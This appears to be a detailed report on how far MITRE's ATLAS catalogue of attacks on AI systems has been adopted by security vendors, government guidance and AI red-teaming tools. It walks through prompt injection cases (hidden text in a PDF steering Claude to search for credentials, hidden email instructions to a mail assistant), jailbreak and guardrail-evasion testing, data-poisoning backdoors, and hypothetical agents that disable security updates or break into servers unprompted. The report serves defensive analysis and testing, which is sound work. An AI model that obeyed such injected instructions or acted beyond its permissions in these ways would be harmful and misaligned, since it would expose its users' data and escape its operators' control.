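An update to this set, published by September 2025, shows that even a simple import needs care. MISP removed the suffix "(ATLAS)" from technique names, so "Valid Accounts (ATLAS)" became "Valid Accounts", the same name as in ATT&CK. The update also listed buying domain names for a later attack under Discovery, the tactic for learning about a system, and listed malicious software packages under Impact. Both placements look like errors and would mislead anyone who browsed the set by tactic.

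ThreatQ, a commercial threat intelligence platform, can also import ATLAS techniques and case studies. These integrations make ATLAS available to many analysts, but don't show how many use its labels. A count of incidents shared through MISP with ATLAS labels would help, but none seems to be public.

Activity around MITRE's own ATLAS data on the code-hosting site GitHub is modest but growing. In March 2025, RepositoryStats counted 57 stars, which users give to projects to bookmark them. That put the project in the 29th percentile of the roughly 622,000 that RepositoryStats tracks. Ecosyste.ms counted 85 stars in November 2025 and 121 by the end of March 2026.

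GitHub stars are a poor measure of use because a vendor can copy the data into a product without starring the repository, and most readers probably use the website. RepositoryStats also found that MITRE had accepted only one proposed change through GitHub's usual process by March 2025, but contributors can send material to MITRE in other ways, so this count is weak evidence of how much outside help it gets.

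Technical barriers probably don't explain slow uptake. MITRE's ATLAS account on GitHub had 16 projects in August 2026, including a version of ATT&CK's Navigator and a copy of the data in STIX, the format that ATT&CK uses. In May, Cunningham and Dotter had said that an assistant for answering questions about ATLAS was planned, and a project for it was public by August. A company whose software already handles ATT&CK should be able to add ATLAS with little extra work.

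### How one company's analysts use the labels

The fullest public account of ATLAS in daily use comes from Expel, a company whose analysts watch customers' systems for attacks. In *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS*, Crone (2026) explains that Expel puts ATLAS labels next to ATT&CK labels on detections that involve AI.

Suppose an employee uploads a supplier's PDF to a workspace where Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can access the company's internal systems. The PDF contains an instruction, in tiny white text, to search for anything that contains credentials and summarise it. Expel looks for instructions that the employee never typed, followed by a search unrelated to the employee's request. It labels the hidden text as indirect prompt injection and the search as tool misuse. According to Crone, an analyst who has never seen such an attack can look up the technique and others under the same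 tactic, and have a short list of things to look for in about a minute.

Expel's rules also say that each detection gets one primary technique and that the label describes observed behaviour, not suspected intent. The second rule could prevent disagreements like the one between Splunk and Elastic over nslookup. Crone's PDF example has two labels, presumably because it involves two detections.

The labels may save analysts time, but Crone gives no measurements, and Expel published the post in the month it launched its service for AI systems. Crone also says that analysts can handle an alert as usual and treat the ATLAS label as added context. By that description, Expel has built in the identifiers, but its analysts' decisions don't depend on them.

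Crone says that Expel covers 13 of the 16 ATLAS tactics. The other three are Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging. Crone says no monitoring service can detect these from inside a customer's network, because the attacker does that work elsewhere.

Even so, ATLAS shares 12 of the 13 tactics with ATT&CK, and Expel included its older detections in the mapping. Crone also doesn't say how many techniques Expel can detect within each tactic, so the figure has the same weakness as ATT&CK coverage percentages.

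### No survey, and one outside opinion

No published survey appears to measure how many organisations use ATLAS. This is a serious gap, because none of the evidence from products shows what customers do with the labels.

The SANS Institute's annual survey on AI would be the obvious place to ask about ATLAS use. The latest edition, published in July 2026, had 536 respondents from cybersecurity and IT, but its headline findings are about other matters. For example, SANS found that 78% of organisations had seen confirmed or suspected "AI-enabled" attacks, meaning attacks in which the attacker used AI. A phishing email written by a chatbot would count, even if it didn't touch any of the victim's AI systems.

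In April, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated ATLAS "Assess" in its Technology Radar, a regular review of tools and methods. The rating means that ATLAS is worth exploring, and it ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". Thoughtworks had found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". It recommended ATLAS for threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone could attack a system, ideally before building it.

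The rating is one company's opinion and doesn't measure how many teams use ATLAS. But it fits the rest of the evidence, because the company would have little reason to recommend exploring a catalogue that most teams already relied on.

Outsiders would also rarely see ATLAS being used for threat modelling. A team might read the ATLAS entry on prompt injection, decide that its assistant shouldn't be able to send email without approval, and publish nothing about it. That decision would depend on ATLAS, and it would be valuable even if no other company used ATLAS. Roberto Rodriguez used ATT&CK on his own in much the same way at Capital One. The public evidence may therefore miss some of the most useful work done with ATLAS.

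### ATLAS and ATT&CK at the same age

ATLAS turned five in June 2026, so it is fairer to compare it with ATT&CK in 2020, when ATT&CK turned five, than with ATT&CK today.

| | ATT&CK around 2020 | ATLAS in 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveyed use | More than 80% of 325 larger companies | No survey found |
| Elastic's rules | ATT&CK techniques guided what Elastic tried to detect | ATLAS tags on some AI-related rules |
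| Labels in products | McAfee advertised ATT&CK labels in its cloud product | Expel advertises ATLAS labels on AI-related detections |

The first row has to remain open. The McAfee survey was flawed, but a company that wanted to advertise ATT&CK labels could use it to show that they had a large audience. No vendor can yet show this for ATLAS.

The second row shows the clearest difference. When Elastic opened its rules to the public in 2020, it said that it preferred to detect attackers' behaviour, which usually meant focusing on ATT&CK techniques. So when ATT&CK was five years old, it was already influencing which detections Elastic wrote. The ATLAS tags look more like labels for detections that Elastic wanted anyway, with the possible exception of the rule with the reference link.

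The two product launches are much more alike. McAfee and Expel each used a young catalogue to set a new product apart, and neither launch proves that customers cared about the catalogue.

ATLAS had a harder start than ATT&CK in one respect, because few large companies had an AI system worth attacking in 2021, while almost all of them had a network to defend in 2015. MITRE added most of the techniques for AI agents only in September 2025, so someone who mainly cares about agents could reasonably say that ATLAS has been useful to them for about a year.

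In other respects ATLAS had an easier start. Analysts had to learn what a technique identifier was when ATT&CK was introduced, but ATLAS could build on ATT&CK's format, tools and reputation. Microsoft was also a sponsor from the beginning. Given those advantages, the small number of tagged rules after five years is a little disappointing, even allowing for how late the market developed.

### Does ATLAS have the incentives that carried ATT&CK?

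Vendors adopted ATT&CK partly because buyers wanted a way to check their claims. Expel and Zenity both say customers should look at ATLAS coverage, but both sell products that they measure with it. Stronger evidence of similar demand for ATLAS would be a bank's purchasing requirements that list ATLAS techniques, or a vendor complaining that it lost a sale over them, but no such example seems to be public.

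The SANS survey suggests that many buyers have other priorities. It found that 63% of organisations had shifted their priorities towards using AI for defence, and only 16% towards protection against AI threats. Half of the leaders reported a formal AI risk programme, so many organisations have no obvious person to ask about ATLAS coverage. Government pressure could change that, as it may have for some later users of ATT&CK.

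The data that defenders need has become much easier to get since Siva Kumar and colleagues did their interviews. Crone says defenders can now collect both administrative records, such as who logged in and which tools an assistant can reach, and content records, which cover what enters the model from people and documents and what the model does with its tools.

Most integrations cover only the administrative records, according to Crone, and those wouldn't reveal the hidden text in the PDF. Expel was still offering its connection to Claude's content records as early access in August 2026. Elastic also has detection rules that check content, including one for credentials in prompts on Amazon's AI service. Another checks ChatGPT's business version for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. It raises an alert only if a message combines at least two common tricks,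 so a document that merely quotes one won't trigger it.

These records do for ATLAS what EDR data did for ATT&CK, and they are becoming available about five years after ATLAS began. Unlike a log of programs, they require a company to keep and search what its staff type into an assistant. Some companies may refuse for privacy reasons, and their analysts will have far fewer uses for ATLAS labels.

ATLAS is mainly for attacks on AI systems, and there are still few public records of them. Expel distinguishes these attacks from attacks that use AI and from careless use of AI by a company's own staff. It says it already detects many attacks that use AI because they look like ordinary intrusions, so ATT&CK labels usually suit them. Careless use may involve no attacker.

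This limits how familiar analysts can become with ATLAS's labels. They learned ATT&CK's common identifiers partly because the same techniques kept appearing in their alerts and reports. An analyst who investigates one prompt injection a year has little reason to remember its ATLAS identifier.

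## What do governments and standards bodies do with ATLAS?

Governments could give companies a reason to learn ATLAS labels even if few customers ask for them. An official document can list ATLAS in a footnote or bibliography, use it to identify threats, recommend it for a task or require it. A bank can ignore a footnote but would have to train its staff to meet a requirement.

The US National Security Agency and six other agencies cite ATLAS in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE document rather than a government one, links ATLAS to the security measures that US federal agencies use. A NIST draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), also refers to ATLAS. So does *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security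 Centre wrote with agencies from four other countries.

| Document | Date | Reference to ATLAS | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment guidance from NSA and partners | April 2024 | Footnote to advice to "assess and document applicable threats" | Listed |
| SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues | April 2025 | A "Related ATLAS ID" for each threat | Source of threats |
| Draft profile by Megas and colleagues | December 2025 | One of 52 references | Listed, at least |
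| AI agent guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | May 2026 | An example of "up-to-date risk taxonomies" | Recommended for threat modelling |

None of the four documents requires anyone to use ATLAS. The two joint guides are better evidence of outside support than the other two, because MITRE staff wrote SAFE-AI and most of the NIST draft's authors work for MITRE.

### From a footnote to a recommendation

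On 15 April 2024, CISA announced joint guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else (*Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024). ATLAS appears only in the guidance's list of works cited, where the footnote on assessing threats leads to the ATLAS matrix and NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

The agencies also wanted AI developers to give customers a threat model of the system. The footnotes on this point cite two documents from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, and don't cite ATLAS.

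Many of the recommendations in the 2024 guidance have identifiers, such as 2.T for the advice to log a model's inputs and outputs. These identifiers come from the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of basic protections that CISA and NIST developed. The agencies evidently saw some value in labelling their advice, but they didn't use ATLAS to do it.

Six of the seven agencies, all but the FBI, also wrote the guidance on AI agents that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. This time they recommend ATLAS in the main text, as one of two example taxonomies for threat modelling before an organisation deploys an agent. The other is OWASP's project on generative AI, so an organisation that used only OWASP's material would still be following the advice.

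This goes further than a footnote, because if a hospital follows the advice and uses ATLAS, someone has to read the catalogue and decide which techniques could work against the hospital's agent. The agencies also advise organisations to have red teams attack their agents, but they don't recommend ATLAS or any other catalogue for choosing the attacks.

ATLAS is also missing from an appendix on the ordinary security work to do before deploying an agent. For that work, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest threat modelling with ATT&CK, MITRE's D3FEND and OWASP's general list of software weaknesses. It is sensible to treat this work separately, since a company needs a secure network before it connects an agent.

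It does mean the company needs two attack catalogues, although the same guidance says AI security shouldn't be "a separate or standalone discipline". Siva Kumar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2020 when they proposed adding attacks on AI to ATT&CK. Using both catalogues is still inconvenient, but less so because ATLAS shares many techniques with ATT&CK.

### Does ATLAS miss attacks on agents?

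Later in the guidance, the agencies also criticise ATLAS, writing that it and OWASP's 2025 list for large language models "focus on LLM vulnerabilities", so some attacks unique to agents may be missing. This seems inconsistent with their earlier description of ATLAS as an up-to-date taxonomy for agentic systems.

Readers can check the criticism against the five invented cases in the guidance. The agencies give no ATLAS labels for these cases, so the labels below are only suggestions.

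| Invented case | Possible ATLAS label |
| --- | --- |
| An attacker takes over a tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments | AI Supply Chain Compromise; AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| An attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer support agent, then reaches the agents for billing and refunds | AI Supply Chain Compromise; Lateral Movement (tactic) |
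| An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs | LLM Prompt Injection; AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Agents overload a system and pass on false information, then one of them picks a harmful tool | Partial match at most |
| Several agents jointly make a payment error that nobody can trace | None |

ATLAS has reasonable labels for the three cases that begin with an attacker. The fourth begins with a design flaw, and the fifth involves no attacker. The guidance also covers other risks without an attacker, such as an agent that disables security updates because its goal is to keep a server running, and these don't belong in a catalogue of attacks.

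The criticism was at least partly out of date when the agencies published it, because MITRE had added 14 techniques for agents in September 2025 and investigated the OpenClaw incidents in February 2026. Perhaps the agencies wrote the passage before then, or perhaps they wanted more detail than these broad labels provide. For example, an analyst can use ATLAS to label the purchasing agent's compromised tool, but the label doesn't explain why other agents trusted the purchasing agent's decisions.

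Their claim that threat intelligence on agents is still developing is better supported. The maturity labels show that few techniques for agents have been used in a recorded incident. Defenders can find a name for most of the attacks in the guidance, but no data on how often criminals use them.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask governments, AI developers and other industries to share more information and "build shared threat taxonomies". They don't ask them to send their evidence to ATLAS, although it already accepts outside contributions. This suggests they see ATLAS as one useful list among several, and not yet as the common language.

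### How SAFE-AI connects a threat to a control

SAFE-AI uses ATLAS in more detail than either joint guide does. US federal departments generally secure their systems by following the seven steps of NIST's Risk Management Framework. These include choosing controls, or security measures, from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, checking that the controls work, and deciding whether the system may operate.

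When Kressel and colleagues published SAFE-AI in April 2025, NIST had not revised its control catalogue for AI. An assessor used to ordinary systems could complete the usual checks without asking where a model's training data came from. SAFE-AI identifies 100 existing controls that AI may affect and links them to threats, using ATLAS as its main source of attacks.

Data poisoning shows how a link works:

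1. **The threat.** SAFE-AI links data poisoning to the ATLAS technique Poison Training Data (AML.T0020).
2. **The concern.** An attacker could plant a backdoor, so that the finished model behaves normally until it receives a particular input.
3. **The controls.** SAFE-AI divides an AI system into its environment, platform, model and data, and lists controls for the parts where they matter.
4. **The remaining risk.** Checks on new data can fail if the trusted data used for comparison is itself incomplete or unrepresentative.

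For the data itself, SAFE-AI lists five controls:

| Control | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| AC-14 | What people may do without logging in |
| CM-07 | Switching off functions that the system doesn't need |
| SC-08 | Protecting data while it travels |
| SI-04 | Monitoring the system for attacks |
| SI-10 | Checking that inputs are valid |

Suppose a tax office trains a fraud detector on records from an outside supplier. Under SI-10, the assessor could ask how the office checks those records before training. The office may already have applied SI-10 to the forms on its website without thinking of training data as an input. The threat gives the assessor a reason to apply the existing control to that data too.

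SAFE-AI also includes sets of interview questions for this purpose. It changes only three of the seven steps (preparing, selecting controls and assessing them), so assessors can keep most of their routine. This makes SAFE-AI a sensible way to introduce ATLAS to people who have no time to learn another framework.

Some of the other links are weaker. SAFE-AI links configuration errors to Active Scanning (AML.T0006), which is a way for attackers to look for weaknesses, not an error itself. It links disclosure of sensitive information to External Harms (AML.T0048), a very broad technique, although the ATLAS matrix reproduced in the same report includes LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057). In such cases, an assessor would learn more from SAFE-AI's own description of the threat than from the ATLAS entry.

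The mapping is also out of date. Its matrix contains LLM Plugin Compromise, which MITRE renamed five months later, and it predates most of ATLAS's techniques for agents. A federal department that relied on SAFE-AI today would have to add those techniques itself.

MITRE says that SAFE-AI is not an official government position, so no department has to use it. There seems to be no public count of the departments that do. SAFE-AI therefore shows that governments can use ATLAS in security assessments, but not that they regularly do.

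### NIST's draft and a possible route to a requirement

The Cyber AI Profile is closer to official policy, though it is voluntary and was still a preliminary draft in December 2025. It adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. ATLAS deals mainly with the first.

Megas and colleagues cite both ATLAS and ATT&CK among their 52 references, along with NIST's own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is a rival set of terms. The ATLAS citation shows that they knew of it, but it gives companies no reason to adopt its labels.

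The draft by Megas and colleagues is also weak evidence of outside interest in ATLAS, because seven of its nine authors are from MITRE, according to NIST's page for the draft. One of them, Marissa Dotter, is apparently the Dotter who co-wrote MITRE's 2026 account of how ATLAS grew. This group was likely to include ATLAS anyway. CISA's support for ATT&CK raised the same problem.

NIST's other AI project, which is developing sets of SP 800-53 controls adapted to generative AI, predictive AI and AI agents, could matter more. These "overlays" would do much of what SAFE-AI does, but with official status. If NIST put ATLAS identifiers beside the controls, federal assessors and their suppliers would see the identifiers in routine work, which would be closer to a requirement than anything in the four documents. If NIST used its own terms instead, departments would have less need for SAFE-AI, and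 ATLAS could lose its best route into federal assessments.

### Labels on live reports

Governments use ATT&CK in more practical ways than they use ATLAS. CISA labels many of its advisories with ATT&CK techniques, and Western Australia's security operations centre publishes an ATT&CK coverage checklist. No government agency appears to do either regularly with ATLAS.

ATLAS is newer than ATT&CK, which explains part of the difference. CISA published its first ATT&CK mapping guide in 2021, six years after ATT&CK became public. ATLAS is only five years old, so the lack of a guide doesn't show that it has fallen behind. CISA's advisories are a better comparison, because CISA was already labelling many of them with ATT&CK techniques before it published the guide.

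A vocabulary probably spreads faster when advisories label attacks with it than when guidance lists it in a bibliography. Staff at a water utility who receive a warning about intruders attacking other utilities have an urgent reason to look up the techniques, but someone reading guidance on AI agents can follow every recommendation without opening the ATLAS website.

Agencies have had few occasions to use ATLAS labels in this way, because few attacks on AI systems are public. For now, an ATLAS label would also help readers less than an ATT&CK label, because few detection rules are tagged with ATLAS techniques. An agency that included an ATLAS label would need to explain what readers should look for.

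Some of the missing reports may be circulating privately. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) compares its AI Incident Sharing initiative to CVE, the public system for numbering software flaws, and to a programme for sharing aviation safety data. The aviation comparison fits better. CVE numbers appear in public warnings, so people throughout the industry learn to use them. The AI incident reports go only to trusted contributors, so most analysts would never see an ATLAS label on them, even if every report had one.

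An agency could publish a short advisory based on such a report without naming the victim. For an attack like the one on the mail assistant, the agency could label the hidden instructions AML.T0051.001 and the misuse of the mail tool AML.T0053, then list the records that would reveal each. Defenders could use the advisory immediately and would learn two ATLAS identifiers from it.

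## Has ATLAS changed how AI systems are tested?

Some AI tests now have ATLAS labels, but there is little public evidence that ATLAS has changed many of the tests themselves. Most testers seem to start from their own list of things that could go wrong and add ATLAS techniques afterwards, if at all.

Part of the reason is that red-teaming has a broader meaning in AI. A red team testing a bank's network acts as an intruder. People who red-team a chatbot may do that too, but they also try to make it write hate speech or explain how to build a weapon. ATLAS helps with testing for intrusions but is much less useful for testing whether a chatbot will produce harmful content.

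### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft helped create ATLAS, so its testers should be among the most likely to use it. In January 2025, its AI red team published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. The team divides the possible effects of an attack into security and safety. For security, it refers to ATT&CK for familiar effects such as stolen data, and to ATLAS for attacks on the model, such as evasion and prompt injection. For safety, it has separate categories, including violence, self-harm and child abuse content.

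ATLAS therefore provides names for one part of the work. Even that isn't independent evidence of adoption, because Ram Shankar Siva Kumar worked on both the 100-product account and the 2020 interviews that led to ATLAS. He also called the catalogue a "de facto Rosetta Stone" in a MITRE announcement.

The same team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that automates much of the testing. *PyRIT*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, lists the harms the toolkit looks for, from made-up facts and harassment to malware and identity theft. According to Microsoft's *Loading Datasets*, users can search their stored test prompts by harm category, data type or their own labels. A team could use ATLAS identifiers as labels, but if ATLAS had guided the design, one would expect a built-in search by technique.

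### System cards

With most major models, AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a system card that describes the model's risks and the tests they ran. None of the leading laboratories appears to arrange its system cards by ATLAS technique, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute don't seem to arrange their public test reports that way either. Nobody has published a count of ATLAS identifiers in these documents, so some may contain a few.

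Laboratories may still consult ATLAS when they plan their tests, but the missing labels make the results harder for readers to compare. A bank that wants to know which of two models better resists prompt injection has to find the relevant results in each system card, then work out whether the laboratories tested the same thing. ATT&CK became popular partly because it saved analysts that kind of work.

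### How test tools label their tests

The free tool promptfoo gives ATLAS the largest role. Users can run every check under ATLAS or only those under one tactic. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* lists checks for 15 of the 16 tactics. Someone who selects the whole set might test for a problem they would otherwise have overlooked, in which case ATLAS would have changed the test.

Some of the checks have little to do with the tactic, however:

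| ATLAS tactic | What it covers in ATLAS | What promptfoo checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource Development | The attacker obtains tools or infrastructure | Whether the system refuses to help with illegal drugs, weapons and cybercrime |
| AI Attack Staging | The attacker prepares the attack, for example on a stand-in model | Whether the system follows hidden instructions, invents facts or exceeds its role |
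| Exfiltration | The attacker steals data | Whether the system leaks personal data or its own instructions |
| AI Model Access | The attacker gains access to a model | Nothing |

Promptfoo's checks for Exfiltration fit that tactic well, but its checks for Resource Development test something else, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss weapons doesn't stop anyone from renting a server for an attack. It would be hard to test a company's chatbot for Resource Development, since the attacker does that work elsewhere. Promptfoo marks AI Model Access as a gap and could have done the same for Resource Development.

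Promptfoo also uses the same indirect prompt injection check for Initial Access, AI Attack Staging and Exfiltration. One weakness can therefore affect the results for all three tactics, much as one Splunk rule could mark six ATT&CK techniques as covered.

In other tools, the ATLAS label has less influence on the choice of test. Users of Dreadnode, a commercial tool, choose from 15 risk categories, such as a leak of the system's hidden instructions. Dreadnode's *Goal Categories* explains that each category comes with "compliance mapping" to ATLAS and to lists from OWASP and NIST, so users get an ATLAS label without having to open ATLAS.

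ZIRAN, a small open-source tool, labels every attack in its library with at least one ATLAS technique. According to ZIRAN's *MITRE ATLAS Mapping*, its developers had already mapped the tool to OWASP's list, so many of the attacks probably existed before the ATLAS labels. ZIRAN uses the October 2025 version of ATLAS and will adopt newer versions in later releases. Until then, its reports can't include techniques MITRE added after the OpenClaw incidents.

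*garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes garak, another free tool, in everyday terms such as data leakage, misinformation and jailbreaks. The tool's tests also carry tags from AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities. One test, which checks whether a model will reproduce a harmless file used to try out antivirus software, has the AVID tags for Information Leak and Adversarial Example. Testers can add tags from other lists in MISP's format, so adding ATLAS should be fairly easy.

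### MITRE's own tests

The website of Atomic Red Team, the library of ATT&CK tests, now shows each test's last update date and which techniques have no tests, according to Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026). No such library seems to cover all of ATLAS, but MITRE has twice built tests for parts of it.

In early 2023 MITRE released Arsenal, a plugin developed with Microsoft that connects Caldera, MITRE's automated testing tool, to Counterfit, Microsoft's tool for attacking AI models. By June 2023 testers could use it for tasks including searching a computer for model files, getting access to a model on a server and preparing an attack on it with Counterfit, according to MITRE's *Arsenal*. MITRE's *ARSENAL* describes a companion plugin, Almanac, which helps testers plan sequences of ATLAS techniques.

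Arsenal comes with several ready-made attackers. One, Tensormancer, finds a model file and prepares an image for the model to classify. MITRE's *Autonomous Adversary Profiles* says all the attackers combine ATT&CK and ATLAS techniques, because AI models rarely stand alone and real attackers would use both. This design is sensible and matches past incidents, in which attackers often reached an AI system by ordinary means.

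But Tensormancer is fictional. ATLAS has no records of groups, so a tester who wants to imitate a known attacker of AI systems has very little to work from.

Arsenal is also dated. Its June 2023 list contains nothing on prompt injection or AI agents, and users had to add the plugin to Caldera themselves. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code last changed in August 2023, five months after the project began. Ecosyste.ms last checked in November 2024, so MITRE could have revived the project since.

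The newer tests come from the Secure AI project. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project produced guidance and playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios included prompt injection against the kind of chatbot an organisation might run for staff or customers. The code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers automatically, so testers can swap models. They could then run the same attack against several models and compare the results.

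In May 2026 MITRE was still planning to release the code, along with new plugins for Caldera. It doesn't seem to have announced a release, but the code might be on its ATLAS GitHub account. The account had 16 projects in August, at least five of which have other purposes.

Testing may not have been the project's main purpose. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says the project aims to speed up work on ATLAS, and mentions incident sharing, threats to generative AI and mitigations, but not tests. The Caldera plugins could still make a real difference, because a security team could use them to run AI tests from software it already uses. Caldera can already load Atomic Red Team's tests and MITRE's plans for imitating known groups, according to the installation notes in MITRE's *Automated Adversary Emulation Platform*.

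### When has somebody tested a technique?

Even with the code, a tester couldn't just check techniques off a list. Suppose a bank sends its mail assistant an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant ignores them. The bank might record a pass for indirect prompt injection. But the assistant might obey the same email if the bank sent it again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

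Ordinary software is more predictable than AI systems. If a detection rule misses a command on a test machine, it will normally miss the same command tomorrow. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine similarly contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, which programmers can prevent reliably by keeping commands separate from data. It argues that prompt injection is unlikely to have a complete fix, because responding to ordinary text is what makes a language model useful. Testers can therefore offer only statistical assurance.

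If an attack works 5% of the time, each attempt has a 95% chance of failing, so the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The attacker therefore has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product stops 95% of such attacks, but an attacker who sends 50 emails at almost no cost would still probably get at least one through.

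The table has a row for seven attempts because NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* uses that number in a sample set-up for garak. With seven tries at one prompt, a tester would miss this weakness about 70% of the time. A full garak run includes many prompts, so it is more likely to find some weakness, but a clean result for any one prompt is weak evidence.

Fifty failed attempts in a row don't prove that a system is safe either. An attack that works 5.8% of the time would still fail every time in about one out of 20 such tests. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can say only that the success rate is below about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts with no successes.

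These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which real attacks often aren't. An attacker will do better than the table shows if they learn from each failure, and worse if the company blocks the sender after the third strange email.

### What a useful result would report

Testers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that make the system misbehave. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that this rate describes a single test session and may not be reproducible. They recommend repeating the test to estimate a typical value. The prompts must also suit the system, such as prompts about banking for a banking chatbot. Comparing success rates between different applications can be misleading.

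Averages can mislead too. Suppose a tester tries 12 wordings of an attack 50 times each, and 30 of the 600 attempts succeed, an average of 5%. If one wording accounts for 25 of the successes, an attacker who finds it will succeed half the time.

The count of harmful answers may be wrong. Testers often use software to judge the answers, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that this software produces false positives and false negatives. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful. If the software catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will report about 93 harmful answers, nearly twice the true number.

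Some of the necessary information can be lost after the test. When DefectDojo, which companies use to track security problems, imports results from PyRIT, it keeps the attack strategy, the objective and the number of conversation turns. However, it leaves out failed attacks because it treats them as passed tests. That makes sense for a list of problems to fix, but a reader who sees three successful attacks can't tell whether the tester made five attempts or 5,000.

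A result that another company could use would need to include:

- the ATLAS technique and sub-technique, and the version of ATLAS
- the exact model, its settings, and the tools and permissions it had
- the number of attempts and successes for each wording
- what counted as success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong
- whether the attacker could change tactics after a failure
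- how many harmless requests the defences blocked

Test results for the mail assistant depend heavily on the definition of success. The model might reply that it will forward the contracts when it has no permission to send them. A tester who looked only at the reply would count the attack as a success, although no contract left the company.

ATLAS provides only the first item on the list, but that item is still useful. Without it, two companies could spend weeks comparing success rates for different attacks.

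### Is ATLAS too coarse for testing language models?

Howard (2025), an independent researcher, thinks ATLAS gives an excellent high-level view of AI risks but lacks detailed coverage of attacks through language, such as making a model take on another identity or using ready-made jailbreak texts. His alternative, InjectLab, has 6 tactics and 19 techniques. Each technique has a test modelled on those in Atomic Red Team, with a prompt, an example of a safe answer and an example of an unsafe one.

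MITRE has added many sub-techniques since Howard wrote this in April 2025. One of them, added by autumn 2025, is a form of prompt injection called Triggered, which depends on a user's action or some other event. Testers can now distinguish it from instructions that an attacker types in directly and from those that a model finds in a document.

This answers only part of Howard's objection, because these sub-techniques describe how the instructions reach the model, while many of his categories describe the content of those instructions. Differences in wording can matter. Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which the performance of guardrails, or filters around a model, varied drastically with the style of jailbreak, and another study in which attackers who disguised their text with unusual characters got past some guardrails in up to 100% of attempts. A set of test prompts in Chinese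 also exposed weaknesses that mostly English sets had missed.

Still, MITRE probably shouldn't give each style its own entry, for much the same reason that SQL injection has none in ATT&CK. Limiting what an assistant can send protects a company whether the attacker uses a polite request or a fictional scenario. Testers need the variations more than defenders do, and could list them under each sub-technique, much as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense does for ATT&CK techniques. The list for prompt injection would never be complete, because people can always phrase an instruction differently.

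InjectLab also shows that finer categories don't solve the statistical problem. The version Howard describes copies a prompt for the user to paste into a chatbot by hand, and few people would do that 50 times for each of 19 techniques.

### Who tests products that protect AI systems?

No independent body seems to test AI security products against ATLAS the way MITRE tests endpoint products against ATT&CK. A bank that wants to buy a prompt injection filter has to rely on the vendor's figures or run its own tests.

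The nearest thing is *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published in June 2026. It reports hands-on tests of how well PyRIT can prepare, carry out and report attacks on AI agents. But PyRIT is a tool for finding weaknesses, not a product that blocks attacks. The association also based the evaluation on its own guide to red-teaming agents, not on ATLAS.

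An ATLAS version of the Evaluations would be possible. The testers would have to give every product the same model and the same assistant. Otherwise, a filter could look good just because the model it protects already resists most attacks. They would also need to include harmless emails to measure false alarms, and to repeat the tests enough times to separate real differences from luck.

Repeating each attack would make the test much larger. MITRE's 2025 round had 11 products and 90 sub-steps, or 990 results before any configuration changes. A test of 10 AI security products on 20 techniques, with 5 wordings and 50 attempts each, would produce 50,000 results. Software can send that many prompts, but someone still has to decide which attacks worked. An automated judge that was wrong 2% of the time would give 1,000 wrong verdicts, and vendors would probably dispute the ones that hurt them.

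## Is AI security settling on ATLAS or on other vocabularies?

AI security isn't settling on ATLAS alone. In October 2026 MITRE gave prompt injection, perhaps the best-known attack in ATLAS, two entries in ATT&CK as well. OWASP, NIST and Cisco also have their own terms for attacks on AI. One reason for the variety is that people use "AI attack" for three different situations:

- **AI as a tool:** an attacker gets a chatbot to write a phishing email to a bank's staff.
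- **AI as the target:** an attacker hides instructions in an email to the bank's AI assistant.
- **AI as the actor:** the bank's own AI agent breaks into another company's server, although nobody told it to.

### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

The fullest public data on AI as a tool for attackers comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers summarised what each user had done with Claude, identified the techniques and labelled them with version 18 of ATT&CK. They chose accounts with enough detail to label, so the sample may not be typical of all the accounts Anthropic banned.

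The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the attacker poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Accounts that used Claude to develop malware | 67% |
| Accounts that used it to disguise files or code | 65% |
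| Accounts that used it to move between computers in a victim's network | 6.5% |
| Median number of techniques per account | 16 |
| Accounts at medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
| Accounts at medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |

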